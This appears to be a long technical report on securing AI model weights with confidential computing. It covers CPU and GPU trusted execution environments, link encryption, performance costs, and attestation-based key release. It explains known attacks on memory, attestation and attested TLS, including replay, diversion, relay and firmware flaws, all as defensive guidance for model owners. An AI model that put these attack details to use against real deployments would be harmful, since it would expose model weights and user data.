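Since v changes at every write, writing the same value twice gives two different ciphertexts, so this method also hides repeats. The version numbers are hard to store securely. There are too many to fit on the chip, and if they are in ordinary memory, an attacker can restore the old line, tag and version number together.

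*The Secure Machine* (2018) describes the counter tree that SGX used to solve this. The tree grouped the version numbers into nodes of eight, and each node had a tag that also depended on a counter in the node above. This continued up to the top level, which stayed on the chip. Writing a line increased its version number and the counters above it. To restore an old line without being detected, an attacker would have to restore every counter on the path to the top, including the one on the chip, which they could not reach.

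The tree works well for small memories. With a single counter at the top, a tree covering 128 mebibytes of memory, or 2^21 lines, needs seven levels of nodes, because 8^7 = 2^21. A terabyte has about 15.6 billion lines and needs 12 levels. With 64-byte nodes, the tree takes up 1/8 + 1/64 + 1/512 + ... = 1/7 of the protected memory, or 143 gigabytes per terabyte. The tags for the data lines take additional space. In the worst case, when none of the needed nodes are cached on the chip, reading one line of data from a terabyte of memory requires 12 more reads. Keeping more counters on the chip would remove some levels, but each level removed multiplies the number of counters needed by eight.

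Intel dropped the tree when it brought SGX to large servers. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2021) explains that reading the tree used too much memory bandwidth and storing it used too much memory. After the switch to AES-XTS, the memory available to SGX rose from 256 megabytes to 512 gigabytes per processor, according to Intel.

Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that, with this change, SGX on servers no longer protects integrity or freshness against someone who attacks the hardware, and that it protects confidentiality only if that person sees each ciphertext just once. The tree had also stopped software attackers from changing memory undetected through an alias, a second address that leads to the same physical memory and bypasses the ownership checks, so Intel had to replace that protection. Firmware now searches for aliases before SGX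 starts, and a marker on each line shows whether an enclave wrote it.

TDX and SEV-SNP don't use a counter tree either. They protect against old data by restricting what the hypervisor can do, and Intel's 2026 paper lists no protection against replay by a physical attacker, even with the integrity tags switched on. Ensuring freshness may not always require this much overhead. In the experiments in *Secure Scattered Memory*, a different method protected against replay with a 10 percent performance overhead compared with AES-XTS. But an owner buying servers today should assume that anyone who can write directly to the memory modules can restore old data.

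### Faults that let the host back in

A genuine TEE can still give the host access if it is badly configured or runs carelessly written software. Most of these faults leave a trace that the owner can look for.

| Fault | What the host gains | Where the owner can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Debug mode allowed | Decrypted memory on request | The policy field of the attestation |
| Old firmware or microcode | Known flaws it can exploit | The version numbers in the attestation |
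| Ciphertext hiding switched off | A view of repeated values | The platform field of an AMD attestation |
| Kernel accepts a substituted page | Control over which data the program reads | An exception in the virtual machine's log |
| Secret written to shared memory | The secret itself | Nowhere in the attestation, only in a test |

Debug mode helps engineers develop the software, but somebody might copy the setting into production. In SEV-SNP, the owner should release the data key only to machines where the debug bit in the policy field is zero. On AWS, if an enclave runs in debug mode, the measurements in its attestation are all zeros.

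Checking version numbers takes more care. An AMD attestation contains both the version now running and the version that determined the signing key. Just after an update, the second can lag behind until AMD publishes a new certificate. Asad and colleagues advise setting a minimum for the second number, but an owner who raises it before then will lock out machines that already have the fix. A recent version number also doesn't prove that a particular fix is active, so the newest AMD attestations list the fixes active when the virtual machine started and those active now. Intel assigns separate security version numbers to the TDX Module, its loaders and the processor, as *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) notes, and the owner has to check all of them.

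Errors that appear while the machine is running are harder to interpret. The processor marks a line as poisoned when a TDX integrity check fails, but it does the same when a memory module develops an uncorrectable error, so a single log entry could mean an attack or a worn-out part. The owner should stop releasing keys to the machine until someone has found the cause. The log should also go to another machine as it is written, since the host can shut down the virtual machine and delete its disk.

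Placing secrets in shared memory is the easiest fault to miss. The virtual machine has to use shared memory to communicate with most devices, and a programmer may put the data key or decrypted weights there by mistake. The attestation will still be valid, as with any flaw in approved software.

To find such mistakes, the owner can load a dummy model on a test machine, using weights and a data key that contain recognisable patterns. While the model loads, answers requests and shuts down, the host repeatedly copies all the memory it can read and searches the copies for the patterns. The search should include crash reports and any logs that leave the virtual machine. A match proves a leak, but a clean result covers only the operations tested. The test should therefore include sending the weights to the GPUs, because that transfer normally passes through shared memory.

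## Extending the protection to GPUs and the links between chips

A processor TEE protects the weights only until the virtual machine sends them to the GPUs. In the example machine, each of the eight GPUs receives 125 gigabytes over PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and the devices plugged into it. An ordinary GPU can't read the virtual machine's private memory, so the virtual machine has to copy the plaintext weights into shared memory, where the hypervisor can read them too.

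The weights then cross the PCIe connection unencrypted. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) cites an earlier attack called Hermes, which rebuilt neural networks without any loss from recorded PCIe traffic alone. The weights remain exposed after loading. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains that a host's administrators can normally read a GPU's memory and change its settings through address ranges that the GPU exposes over PCIe. A processor TEE alone would therefore protect the weights only for the few minutes of loading, not for the months in which the model runs.

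### NVIDIA's confidential mode, step by step

Jain and colleagues cite an estimate that NVIDIA makes about 92 percent of AI accelerators. The company introduced a confidential mode with its Hopper generation of GPUs (such as the H100 and H200) and kept it in Blackwell (such as the B200 and B300). The mode works only with a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor.

NVIDIA publishes few details about how the mode works internally. Gu and colleagues, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, reconstructed its workings using a single H100 in an AMD server. They modified the open-source parts of NVIDIA's driver to record what passed between the driver and the GPU, then compared the results with NVIDIA's patents.

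**Boot.** After an administrator switches the mode on, it takes effect at the GPU's next reset. A small controller on the chip, the Foundation Security Processor, starts first. It checks NVIDIA's signature on the firmware for the GPU System Processor, which manages the rest of the GPU. The driver supplies this firmware through unprotected memory, so the host could alter it, but altered firmware would fail the signature check. A third controller, SEC2, handles most of the security work once the GPU is running.

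**Authentication.** NVIDIA burns a unique private key into every GPU during manufacture. At boot, the GPU combines its built-in secret with measurements of its firmware to derive an attestation key, which it uses to sign a report on its state. The owner's software checks this report before sending any work. According to NVIDIA's release notes (2025), the driver accepts no work until this software, or the user, sets a "ready" bit. In developer mode, the bit is already set at boot but attestation fails, so an owner should rely on attestation rather than the bit.

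**Session keys.** The driver and the GPU System Processor agree on a master secret using SPDM, an industry protocol for authenticating devices and setting up encrypted sessions. They derive every other key from this secret. An H100 has 44 of these derived keys: six for the System Processor, six for SEC2, and 32 for the eight copy engines, the circuits that move data in and out of GPU memory. Each copy engine has four keys, one per direction for the driver and one per direction for ordinary programs.

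**Encrypted transfer.** A 50-megabyte chunk of weights then takes the following path:

1. The virtual machine decrypts the chunk with the data key in its private memory.
2. NVIDIA's software encrypts it again with a session key, using AES-GCM, and puts the result in a staging buffer in shared memory.
3. A copy engine fetches the ciphertext over PCIe and checks its tag.
4. The copy engine decrypts the chunk into the compute protected region, the part of GPU memory closed to the host.

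Each channel uses a counter as its nonce, so the tag check fails if the host resends an old ciphertext. NVIDIA warns that if the counter runs out in the eight-GPU Hopper mode, transfers fail and the application crashes, which is better than reusing a nonce. In August 2025, neither that mode nor Blackwell could replace session keys while running. In the Hopper mode, the owner had to restart the virtual machine to get new keys.

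A firewall in the GPU blocks the host from the protected region and from most control registers. Gu and colleagues tested it by reading a 16-megabyte address range four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads. With confidential computing mode off, 7.94 percent of the reads returned a non-zero value. With it on, 1,042 reads (0.02 percent) did. NVIDIA has not documented what these locations do, so outsiders can't judge whether any of them is dangerous.

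Once a compute engine on the GPU has used protected memory, it can't access anything outside that region, so a program running on it can't write the weights directly to unprotected memory. Data leaves through the copy engines, which encrypt it. When the GPU resets, SEC2 deletes the session keys and wipes the memory before the host can access it again.

### What the host can still observe

Gu and colleagues examined six paths that data take between the virtual machine and the GPU. The path for the driver's commands encrypts their contents but leaves the headers in plaintext. A hostile host could use these headers to track commands, or alter two pointers to make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder commands. Transfer times also partly revealed transfer sizes, since transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or less. SEC2 can decrypt but not encrypt, so its signals that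 a task has finished are unprotected.

None of these leaks exposes the weights, but Gu and colleagues could not fully check the path the weights take through CUDA, NVIDIA's software platform for GPU programs, because the important parts of CUDA are closed-source. They saw CUDA request the right keys and call encryption functions, and inferred the rest, so they rated the path's confidentiality and integrity as unknown.

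A later experiment supplies part of the missing evidence. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) moved 8.25 gibibytes from a GPU to a virtual machine and counted the calls to the decryption function. The calls handled 8.44 gibibytes, so essentially all the data had been encrypted. Weights travel the other way, from the virtual machine to the GPU, but an owner can check that transfer by running the dummy-model test described earlier on the staging buffers.

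### Are the weights encrypted in GPU memory?

Vendors often give the impression that model weights stay encrypted in GPU memory. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* promises that models "remain cryptographically protected throughout the entire lifecycle of execution". Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, list GPU memory among the places where the weights stay encrypted. Jain and colleagues disagree, writing that the weights are in plaintext in GPU memory and that confidential mode only controls who may read them.

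Jain and colleagues are right that Hopper leaves GPU memory unencrypted, and most likely right about the B200 as well. Gu and colleagues independently state that code and data must be in plaintext in GPU memory at runtime. NVIDIA's release notes also support this, since they describe encryption between a GPU and its memory only for the RTX PRO 6000, whose memory chips are outside the GPU package. For Hopper and the B200, they mention encrypted transfers to the virtual machine but no memory encryption. Asad and Grunseid's statement is weak evidence against this because they measured speed and assumed the security guarantee held.

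*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) provides the best evidence to the contrary. It also reports that the H100's memory is unprotected, but it says that the B100, another Blackwell GPU, encrypts its memory. The researchers could not test this because no cloud provider offered the B100 in confidential mode at the time. Until NVIDIA documents memory encryption for its large datacenter GPUs, an owner should assume that the weights in GPU memory are in plaintext.

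Access control can work as well as encryption against an attacker who can only run software on the host, provided the access control has no flaws. But if a firmware flaw opens the protected region, the attacker can read the weights, because they are stored there unencrypted.

Physical attacks are harder on a GPU than on a processor's memory modules. These GPUs use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips sealed in the same package as the GPU, so an attacker can't unplug the memory or slide an interposer underneath it. NVIDIA's threat model excludes attacks that open the package, and Gu and colleagues note that trying this would probably destroy the chip. That risk may deter most attackers, but a state with a laboratory and a supply of identical GPUs to practise on might accept the losses, so an owner aiming for SL5 can't rule the attack out.

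Jain and colleagues propose making weights stolen from memory harder to use. Inference software normally stores weights in large continuous blocks, in a predictable order, which helps a thief work out where each layer begins. Their software shuffles the layers and scatters them across memory while the model runs normally. They say the aim is to make the attacker do more work, not to keep the weights secret. An attacker who also obtains the map of the scattered pieces can put them back together.

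### From staging buffers to encrypted links

With the staging buffer, a processor core has to do the encryption, and NVIDIA's programmers have to protect each kind of data separately. This approach misses things like the plaintext headers and signals that Gu and colleagues found. Encrypting the link in hardware would protect everything that crosses it.

Two standards let a GPU read and write a virtual machine's private memory directly, without the staging buffer. Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) encrypts and authenticates PCIe traffic in the circuits at each end of the link. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) governs which devices a virtual machine trusts and when. The GPU gets direct access after the virtual machine has checked and accepted it.

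| | Encrypted staging buffer | IDE with TDISP |
|---|---|---|
| Where encryption happens | In software on the processor, and in the GPU | In hardware at both ends of the link |
| What it covers | Data that the software encrypts | All traffic on the protected link |
| What the GPU can read | Shared memory | The virtual machine's private memory |
| Hardware required | A GPU with confidential mode and a processor TEE | Support in the GPU, the processor and any PCIe switch between them |

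Direct access also requires the owner to trust the GPU's firmware more. Faulty firmware could let the GPU read any private memory the virtual machine had opened to it, including any keys stored there, whereas with staging buffers the GPU receives only what the virtual machine sends.

Owners can't yet rely on PCIe link encryption and TDISP to replace staging buffers. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes both methods, but Gu and colleagues note that NVIDIA's driver version 590 supported only staging buffers on Hopper and Blackwell. Linux gained its first support for PCIe link encryption in February 2026, with more still to be added. In mid-2026, Asad and Grunseid found that TDISP was still not shipping for their combination of Intel processors and B200 GPUs.

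### Links between GPUs

Because the example model is split across eight GPUs, the GPUs have to exchange intermediate results at every layer. They do this over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs, and through switches called NVSwitches.

On Hopper, putting all eight GPUs in one confidential virtual machine requires a mode called Protected PCIe, which leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted. Gu and colleagues say NVIDIA chose this for performance. Someone who can tap the NVLink connections could read or alter the traffic. In normal operation, the traffic consists of intermediate results, which may reveal users' text, and the weights stay on their GPUs. If the software loads one GPU by copying weights from another, however, the weights also cross the unencrypted link.

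Blackwell has encryption circuits for NVLink. According to an answer in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, they run at close to the link's full speed. Software support came later. In August 2025 NVIDIA supported only one B200 per confidential virtual machine, too few for a model of the example's size. By July 2026 it supported up to eight B200s or B300s with encrypted NVLink.

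NVIDIA has announced the Vera Rubin NVL72, which connects 72 Rubin GPUs in one rack. In *Confidential AI Solutions*, NVIDIA promises confidential computing across the rack at close to unencrypted speed, including over NVLink-C2C, the connection between CPUs and GPUs. VentureBeat reports that each Rubin GPU has an NVLink bandwidth of 3.6 terabytes per second, twice that of Blackwell. Encryption will therefore have to handle twice the traffic per GPU, and NVIDIA's speed claim needs independent measurement.

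A larger protected group would also help with larger models. Asad and Grunseid measured 183 gigabytes of usable memory on a B200, so eight B200s hold about 1.46 terabytes. The example model fits, with room for working data, but a 3-terabyte model would need more than one eight-GPU server.

### Links between servers

When a model spans several servers, the data also cross a network. MACsec encrypts Ethernet traffic between two directly connected devices, such as a server and a switch. Each switch decrypts the traffic and encrypts it again for the next hop, so whoever controls a switch can read it. IPsec encrypts traffic between two endpoints, so the switches in between carry only ciphertext. An owner who doesn't trust the datacenter's network therefore needs IPsec or another end-to-end method, such as the TLS encryption used on the web. MACsec can still add protection against someone tapping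 a cable.

Encrypted connections should start and end inside the confidential virtual machines, unless the owner can attest the host's network card and include it in the TEE. If the network card runs IPsec, the data reach it in plaintext, and the host's administrators may control the card.

Confidential mode slows data transfers between GPUs on different servers. GPUs in large clusters normally use GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read GPU memory directly, but NVIDIA lists it as incompatible with the mode. Data must instead go through the encrypted staging buffer to the virtual machine, over the network to the other virtual machine, and through a second staging buffer to the destination GPU. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the slowdown, but they expect it to cause trouble for systems that read prompts on one server and generate answers on another, because these have to move large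 amounts of working data quickly.

### Other ways to protect an accelerator

NVIDIA's mode, one of three designs in the white paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, connects a TEE on the processor to one on the accelerator through an encrypted channel. The weights are in plaintext inside both TEEs, so a serious flaw in either can expose them.

If the only TEE were on the accelerator, the owner would no longer have to trust a whole operating system on the processor with plaintext weights. The accelerator would prove its own state, receive the data key and decrypt the weight file, while the processor would handle only ciphertext. But the accelerator would need to handle the keys and run much of the inference software itself.

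The remaining design is for accelerators that have no TEE. Access to the accelerator goes through a TEE on the processor, and the rest of the machine has to block every other route. This can stop other software on the host from reaching the accelerator, but an accelerator that can't decrypt its input must receive plaintext over the link, where someone with physical access might record it.

Google and AWS design their own AI chips, TPUs and Trainium, and also design and run the servers around them. Trainium servers use Nitro, so they have the same dependence on AWS described earlier. Google announced in November 2025 that its Private AI Compute service runs Gemini models on TPUs inside what it calls Titanium Intelligence Enclaves. That service protects users' requests to Google's own models, which is a different task from protecting weights that another developer brings to Google's cloud.

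A developer may want to serve one model on several kinds of chip. Jain and colleagues point out that a single accelerator without the protection breaks the chain of trust. The weights are then only as safe as they are on the least protected chip.

### What the protection costs

Two benchmarks from 2026 measured the performance overhead of confidential mode on Blackwell by running the same workload with the mode on and off. Both come from companies with an interest in the result. Both also used a virtual machine when the mode was off, so an owner moving from a server without virtual machines may see additional overhead.

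In its July 2026 benchmark, NVIDIA ran Qwen3.5, a model with 397 billion parameters, on a server with B300 GPUs and Intel TDX. It varied the load from 4 to 256 simultaneous requests, each with a 1,024-token answer. With prompts of 1,024 tokens, the protection reduced throughput by 2.0 to 7.5 percent, or 4.9 percent on average. With prompts of 8,192 tokens, it reduced throughput by 1.0 to 3.6 percent, or 2.8 percent on average. NVIDIA summarises this as "up to 98%" of normal performance, but only two of the 14 configurations reached that level.

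Asad and Grunseid tested a wider range of workloads on a server with eight B200s and Intel TDX. They kept the disks, models and GPUs the same within each pair of runs.

| Workload | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|
| One GPU, 8-billion-parameter model, standard software | 34–39% less throughput |
| One GPU, 72-billion-parameter model, patched software, varying load | Less than 1% |
| Eight GPUs, 229-billion-parameter model, 2,048-token answers | 2.8–3.6% less throughput |
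| Four GPUs, same model and requests | 1.5% less throughput |
| Eight GPUs, same model, 256-token answers | 14.4% less throughput |
| Eight GPUs, training a 41-billion-parameter model | 13% more time per step |
| The same training with 8-bit arithmetic | 24% more time per step |

The large differences have two main causes. One is a fixed delay each time the processor starts a task on the GPU. Starting a task took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode, because the command has to go through an encrypted channel. Generating one token for each request in a batch can take well over a hundred tasks. In a test with 181 tasks per step, confidential mode increased the time per step from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When the program recorded all the tasks in advance and started them together, confidential mode increased the time by only 4 percent.

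Asad and Grunseid estimate the overhead of a step by multiplying the number of tasks by 12 microseconds. For the 181 tasks, this gives about 2.2 milliseconds, well below the 3.7 milliseconds they measured. They also found an overhead of about 31 microseconds per task on a machine with eight GPUs in confidential mode. The 12-microsecond figure is therefore best treated as a minimum.

The fixed overhead slows small models most because their steps are short. The standard software made this worse. It normally copies each new token back to the processor while the GPU starts the next step, but in confidential mode the GPU had to wait for the copy, and the share of time it was busy fell from 74 to 57 percent. Moving the copy to a separate worker removed the wait. Asad and Grunseid report that this patch cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, the same as without confidential mode.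 The two single-GPU rows in the table don't isolate the patch's effect because they use different models.

Results from an older GPU fit this explanation. In *EnclaveX*, Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one H200, with prompts and answers of only 128 tokens. Throughput fell by 63 percent when the GPU handled one request at a time and by 35 percent when it handled 64. The GPU does more work per step with a larger batch, so the fixed overhead takes up a smaller share of the time. These figures don't show that Hopper is inherently slower than Blackwell in confidential mode, because the software and workloads also differed.

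The other main cause is encrypted traffic between GPUs. Asad and Grunseid found that encryption reduced NVLink bandwidth by 11 to 18 percent in direct copies, and that a small write took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7. For an operation that combines results from several GPUs, they report a 10 percent loss, but the speeds they list, 156 and 185 gigabytes per second, work out to a 16 percent loss.

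The slowdown depends on the workload. Reading a prompt makes the GPUs exchange results for all its tokens at once, while generating an answer involves much smaller exchanges. Workloads with short answers slow down more because the delay from reading the prompt is spread over fewer tokens. Summarising documents in a sentence or sorting messages into categories would therefore slow down more than writing long reports.

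The loss also depends on how the developer splits the model across GPUs. In one test, two GPUs shared each attention layer, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another, and the loss grew from 9 to 14.5 percent as prompts lengthened from about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. In another test, with a different model, each GPU ran whole attention layers, and the loss shrank from 11 to 2 percent over the same range. Using fewer GPUs also reduces the traffic. The four-GPU setup in the table kept 94 percent of the eight-GPU throughput.

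Confidential mode slows training more than most inference because the GPUs exchange data throughout training. At 13 percent more time per step, a 90-day training run would take about 102 days. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest training inside a TEE from the start, which would add this delay if the eight-GPU result holds for a large cluster. It may not, because a cluster also depends on network links that confidential mode slows down, and Asad and Grunseid did not test those links.

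### Loading the example model

Encryption slows PCIe transfers far more than it slows inference. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes per second to each GPU in one set of tests and 3.5 in another, compared with 51.6 without encryption. For the 1-terabyte example, these rates give the following loading times:

| Transfer | Rate per GPU | All eight GPUs at once | One GPU after another |
|---|---|---|---|
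| Unencrypted | 51.6 GB/s | 2.4 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Encrypted, higher rate | 10 GB/s | 12.5 seconds | 100 seconds |
| Encrypted, lower rate | 3.5 GB/s | 36 seconds | 286 seconds |

The times for all eight GPUs assume that each one loads at its full rate while the others are loading. This is plausible because each GPU has its own encrypted session, which uses only about one processor core. Adding threads doesn't speed up a session, and with 16 threads the rate to a single GPU dropped to 5.4 gigabytes per second.

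Storage may be slower than any of these rates. Supplying eight GPUs at 10 gigabytes per second each would require storage that delivers 80 gigabytes per second. If storage is slower than that, it determines the loading time whether or not PCIe is encrypted.

The slow transfers matter more if the model doesn't fit in GPU memory. Some inference software then keeps part of the weights in the processor's memory and sends them to the GPU as needed. Sending 10 gigabytes takes about 0.2 seconds without encryption and 1 to 3 seconds with it, and the software may have to do this for every token. An owner who uses confidential mode should therefore have enough GPU memory for the whole model plus the 700 megabytes that the mode reserves on each B200.

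## Proving what a machine is running before releasing the key

The isolation in a processor or GPU protects the weights only if it is switched on and the approved software is running inside it. The model's owner often can't inspect the machine, which may be in another company's datacenter, so a key broker, a service with permission to unwrap the data key, checks it remotely. The broker releases the key only to a machine whose attestations satisfy the owner's policy.

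### The exchange, step by step

Suppose the eight-GPU machine has just started, with AMD's SEV-SNP protecting its virtual machine, and needs the data key for the 1-terabyte file.

1. The machine contacts the broker, which replies with a challenge, n. This is a 32-byte random number that the broker will accept once, within a few minutes.
2. Software inside the TEE generates a new key pair. The private key stays in the TEE's memory. Call the public key pk.
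3. The software computes r = Hash(n ‖ pk) and gives r to the Secure Processor. The Secure Processor puts r in a field reserved for the virtual machine's own data, adds the software measurement, the firmware versions and the debug setting, and signs the whole report with its attestation key.
4. The software asks each of the eight GPUs for a signed report that also contains r.
5. The machine sends the broker pk, the nine reports, and the certificates that link the attestation keys to AMD and NVIDIA.
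6. The broker recomputes r from its own copy of n and the pk it received, then checks every report against the policy.
7. If every check passes, the broker has the HSM unwrap the data key, encrypts the key to pk and sends it. It marks n as used.
8. The TEE decrypts the data key with its private key, deletes the private key and starts loading the weights.

The host carries all these messages and can read them, but the data key crosses the network only in encrypted form. The broker briefly handles the unencrypted data key in step 7, so it should also run in a TEE or an HSM.

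### What each check prevents

| Check | Attack that succeeds without it |
|---|---|
| The challenge is new and unused | The attacker resends an old report whose private key they have since stolen |
| The report contains Hash(n ‖ pk) | The attacker sends a genuine report with their own public key and receives the data key |
| The certificates lead to AMD or NVIDIA | The attacker invents a chip in software and signs any report they like |
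| The signature matches the report | The attacker edits the measurement in a genuine report |
| The manufacturer has not revoked the certificate | The attacker uses an attestation key already known to be stolen |
| Firmware is recent enough | The attacker starts a genuine chip with old firmware and exploits a known flaw |
| The measurement is on the approved list | The attacker runs a program in a genuine TEE that writes the weights to disk |
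| Debugging is off | The host reads the TEE's memory |
| Eight GPUs report confidential mode on | The host reads the weights from an unprotected GPU |

Developers have made mistakes with several of these checks in real products. Keylime, an open-source attestation system, used a fixed challenge written into the program instead of a new random number, which allowed replays, according to Vulners' *Keylime has a hardcoded attestation challenge nonce that allows replay attacks*. In the exchange above, an attacker who replayed an old report would also need the matching private key, because the broker would encrypt the data key to the public key in that report. The one-time challenge limits how long a stolen private key stays useful.

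Mistakes in the link between the report and the public key are more serious. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) lists a critical flaw that the confidential computing platform Cocos AI disclosed in August 2026. Its software could accept an AMD report in which the field for r was empty, so nothing tied the report to the sender's key. Constellation, software from Edgeless Systems, had an earlier and subtler fault. It linked the public key to a machine's security chip but not to the software that the chip had measured (GitLab, *User data in TPM attestation vulnerable to MITM*, 2023). An insider at the cloud provider could therefore have added their own machine to a customer's cluster. Edgeless Systems fixed this in version 2.5.2.

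A GPU report containing r proves that a genuine GPU answered this challenge, but that GPU could be in a different machine. The approved software prevents this substitution by sending weights only through the encrypted session it set up with a GPU it authenticated. The processor's measurement therefore has to cover the GPU driver as well as the inference software.

Revocation depends on an up-to-date list from the manufacturer. If the broker treats a failed download as proof that nothing has been revoked, an attacker can disable the check by blocking the connection. The broker should refuse to release keys once its list is too old, even though this lets the same attacker cause an outage.

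### Writing the policy

Most of the policy for the example machine is a short list of requirements: debugging off, minimum firmware versions, and eight GPUs in confidential mode. The measurement takes more work because the owner cannot tell from a hash what the program does.

The owner should calculate the expected value, called the reference measurement, from the software itself. Copying it from a running machine would approve whatever that machine contained, including an intruder's changes. To connect the measurement to source code that people can audit, the owner needs a reproducible build, meaning that anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets exactly the same bytes. Timestamps, file order and random values in the compiler commonly prevent this. If the build isn't reproducible, whoever controls the build server can insert a backdoor that auditors won't see in the source.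 Two teams can check a reproducible build by compiling the source separately and comparing hashes, although a compromised compiler used by both would insert the same backdoor in both builds.

The measurement may also cover less than the owner thinks. In a confidential virtual machine, it usually covers the firmware and kernel that load at launch, but not the disk image that holds the inference software. A common solution is to put a hash of the disk image in the kernel's startup settings, measure those settings, and have the kernel check each block it reads. If the hash is missing, the host can replace the inference software without changing the measurement. Edgeless Systems disclosed a related flaw in another product, Contrast, in August 2026. The policies Contrast generated didn't detect every substitution of a program image, and Sardar and colleagues list the severity as between 9 and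 10 out of 10.

Anyone who can edit the policy can get the weights, so the owner should require several people to sign each policy, with at least one from outside the team that writes the software. Each policy also needs a version number, and the broker should refuse any version older than the current one. Otherwise, an attacker could restore an old, correctly signed policy that still approves a flawed program.

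Publishing the approved measurements makes it harder to change the software secretly. According to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, Apple does this for Private Cloud Compute, its service for running AI requests. Apple records every production build in a public log, and users' devices communicate only with machines whose measurements match an entry in the log. A developer of secret weights could publish only the hashes of its builds, and an insider who approved a malicious build would still leave a public record.

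### Updates and emergency patches

For a routine update, the owner adds the new measurement, restarts the machines with the new software and removes the old measurement. The last step is easy to forget because everything works without it. But as long as the broker accepts the old measurement, an attacker can start the old version and exploit any flaw that the update fixed.

An urgent firmware update forces the owner to choose between exposure and downtime. Suppose AMD fixes a serious flaw, and the cloud provider can update ten of the owner's 40 machines each night. If the owner raises the minimum firmware version immediately, an old machine that restarts can't get the data key until the provider updates it. If the owner waits until all the machines are updated, the broker will release the key to vulnerable machines for up to four days. The owner could instead list the old machines as temporary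 exceptions to the new minimum, each with an expiry date in the signed policy, and remove them as the provider updates them.

Raising the minimum version doesn't take the data key back from a vulnerable machine that already has it. The owner has to shut that machine down and, if somebody may have exploited the flaw, treat the data key as stolen. An emergency procedure shouldn't let one person approve new software, because an attacker could stage an emergency to use it. Preparing signers in different time zones is safer than requiring fewer signers during an emergency.

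### Why approved software can still leak the weights

Attestation can miss flaws in the approved software, and it can also miss a later takeover of that software. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust in confidential virtual machines, describes attestation as verifying a workload's initial state. If an intruder later takes over the inference software through a malicious request, the launch measurement doesn't change, so repeating the attestation produces the same value.

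Three flaws in Contrast show how this can happen. GitLab's *Contrast BadAML injection allows arbitrary code execution* (March 2026) described an attack through the tables that a host uses to tell a virtual machine about its hardware. The tables can contain small programs, which the Linux kernel runs, so a hostile host could use this normal kernel feature to run its own code inside the TEE. An owner who measured only the kernel would still see the expected value.

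The next month, GitLab's *Contras Affected by CopyFile Policy Subversion via Symlinks* (2026) reported a mistake in Contrast's rules for copying files into the virtual machine. A program on the host could use it to overwrite important files and take over the virtual machine while following the rules the customer had approved.

Approved software can also run with secrets that an attacker chose. GitLab's *Contrast's unauthenticated recovery allows Coordinator impersonation* (2025) describes this problem in the Coordinator, the Contrast program that attests a customer's workloads and issues their certificates. An attacker could start a genuine copy and supply the secret seed from which it derives its keys. The copy would pass validation even though the attacker knew the seed. An owner who sends weights or keys to such a service needs to check its identity as well as its measurement.

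### When the attestation and the connection belong to different machines

Some systems send secrets through an encrypted connection instead of encrypting them to a public key in the attestation. They use attested TLS, which adds attestation to TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic. The client must know that the machine whose attestation it checked is the one at the other end of the connection. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) notes that a valid TLS identity and a valid attestation aren't enough if they come from different endpoints.

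In a diversion attack, the attacker redirects the connection to the wrong machine, which may run the approved software in a genuine TEE but be under the attacker's physical control. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, found this weakness in Intel's RA-TLS and in a draft internet standard. Both replaced the server's ordinary certificate with an attestation, so the client learned what software the server was running but no longer whose server it was. A separate draft published through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) traces the diversion attacks to attestations that lack a unique hardware identifier.

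In a relay attack, the attacker obtains an attestation from a genuine machine and presents it to the client over their own connection. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, Viacheslav Dubeyko and Jean-Marie Jacquet studied this attack in a second paper, accepted at the security conference ESORICS for 2026. They used ProVerif, a program that searches a formal description of a protocol for attacks by someone who controls the network. The analysis treats the ciphers as unbreakable, so any attack it finds comes from the design of the messages or from a key that the formal description allows to leak.

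*Formal Analysis of Attested TLS* (Sardar, 2026) models TLS 1.3 with the server in the TEE and no authentication of the client. In the handshake that starts a TLS connection, the client chooses a secret number x and sends g^x, and the server chooses y and sends g^y. Both can compute g^xy, but an eavesdropper can't. From this shared secret and the messages exchanged so far, they derive a handshake key and later an application key. The application key protects the client's secrets, and the paper gives a decryption key as an example.

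Systems that attest during the handshake place a value in the attestation to link it to the connection. The September draft by Sardar and colleagues lists seven choices:

| Value in the attestation | Where the draft found it |
|---|---|
| Client's TLS nonce, a random number sent in every handshake | No current system listed |
| Client's attestation nonce, sent specially for this purpose | No current system listed |
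| Early exporter, a value computed from the client's first message | No current system listed |
| Server's public key | No current system listed |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | No current system listed |
| Attestation nonce and server's public key | Contrast, Cocos AI 0.8.2, Meta's updated design, and a test implementation from the Confidential Computing Consortium |
| Attestation nonce, server's public key and early exporter | Version 6 of the draft internet standard |

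None of the seven methods prevented relay attacks. If the attestation includes only the client's nonce, an attacker can forward the nonce to a genuine machine and pass back the attestation it returns. The early exporter doesn't solve the problem because it contains no secret shared by the two ends of the connection. Adding the server's public key helps until the private key leaks. The attacker can then sign the handshake with the stolen key and present the genuine machine's attestation.

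*Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, 2026) also reported that the security company Trail of Bits had missed the relay attack when it reviewed Meta's system. The review did not use formal methods, and it covered an earlier design that used only the client's TLS nonce.

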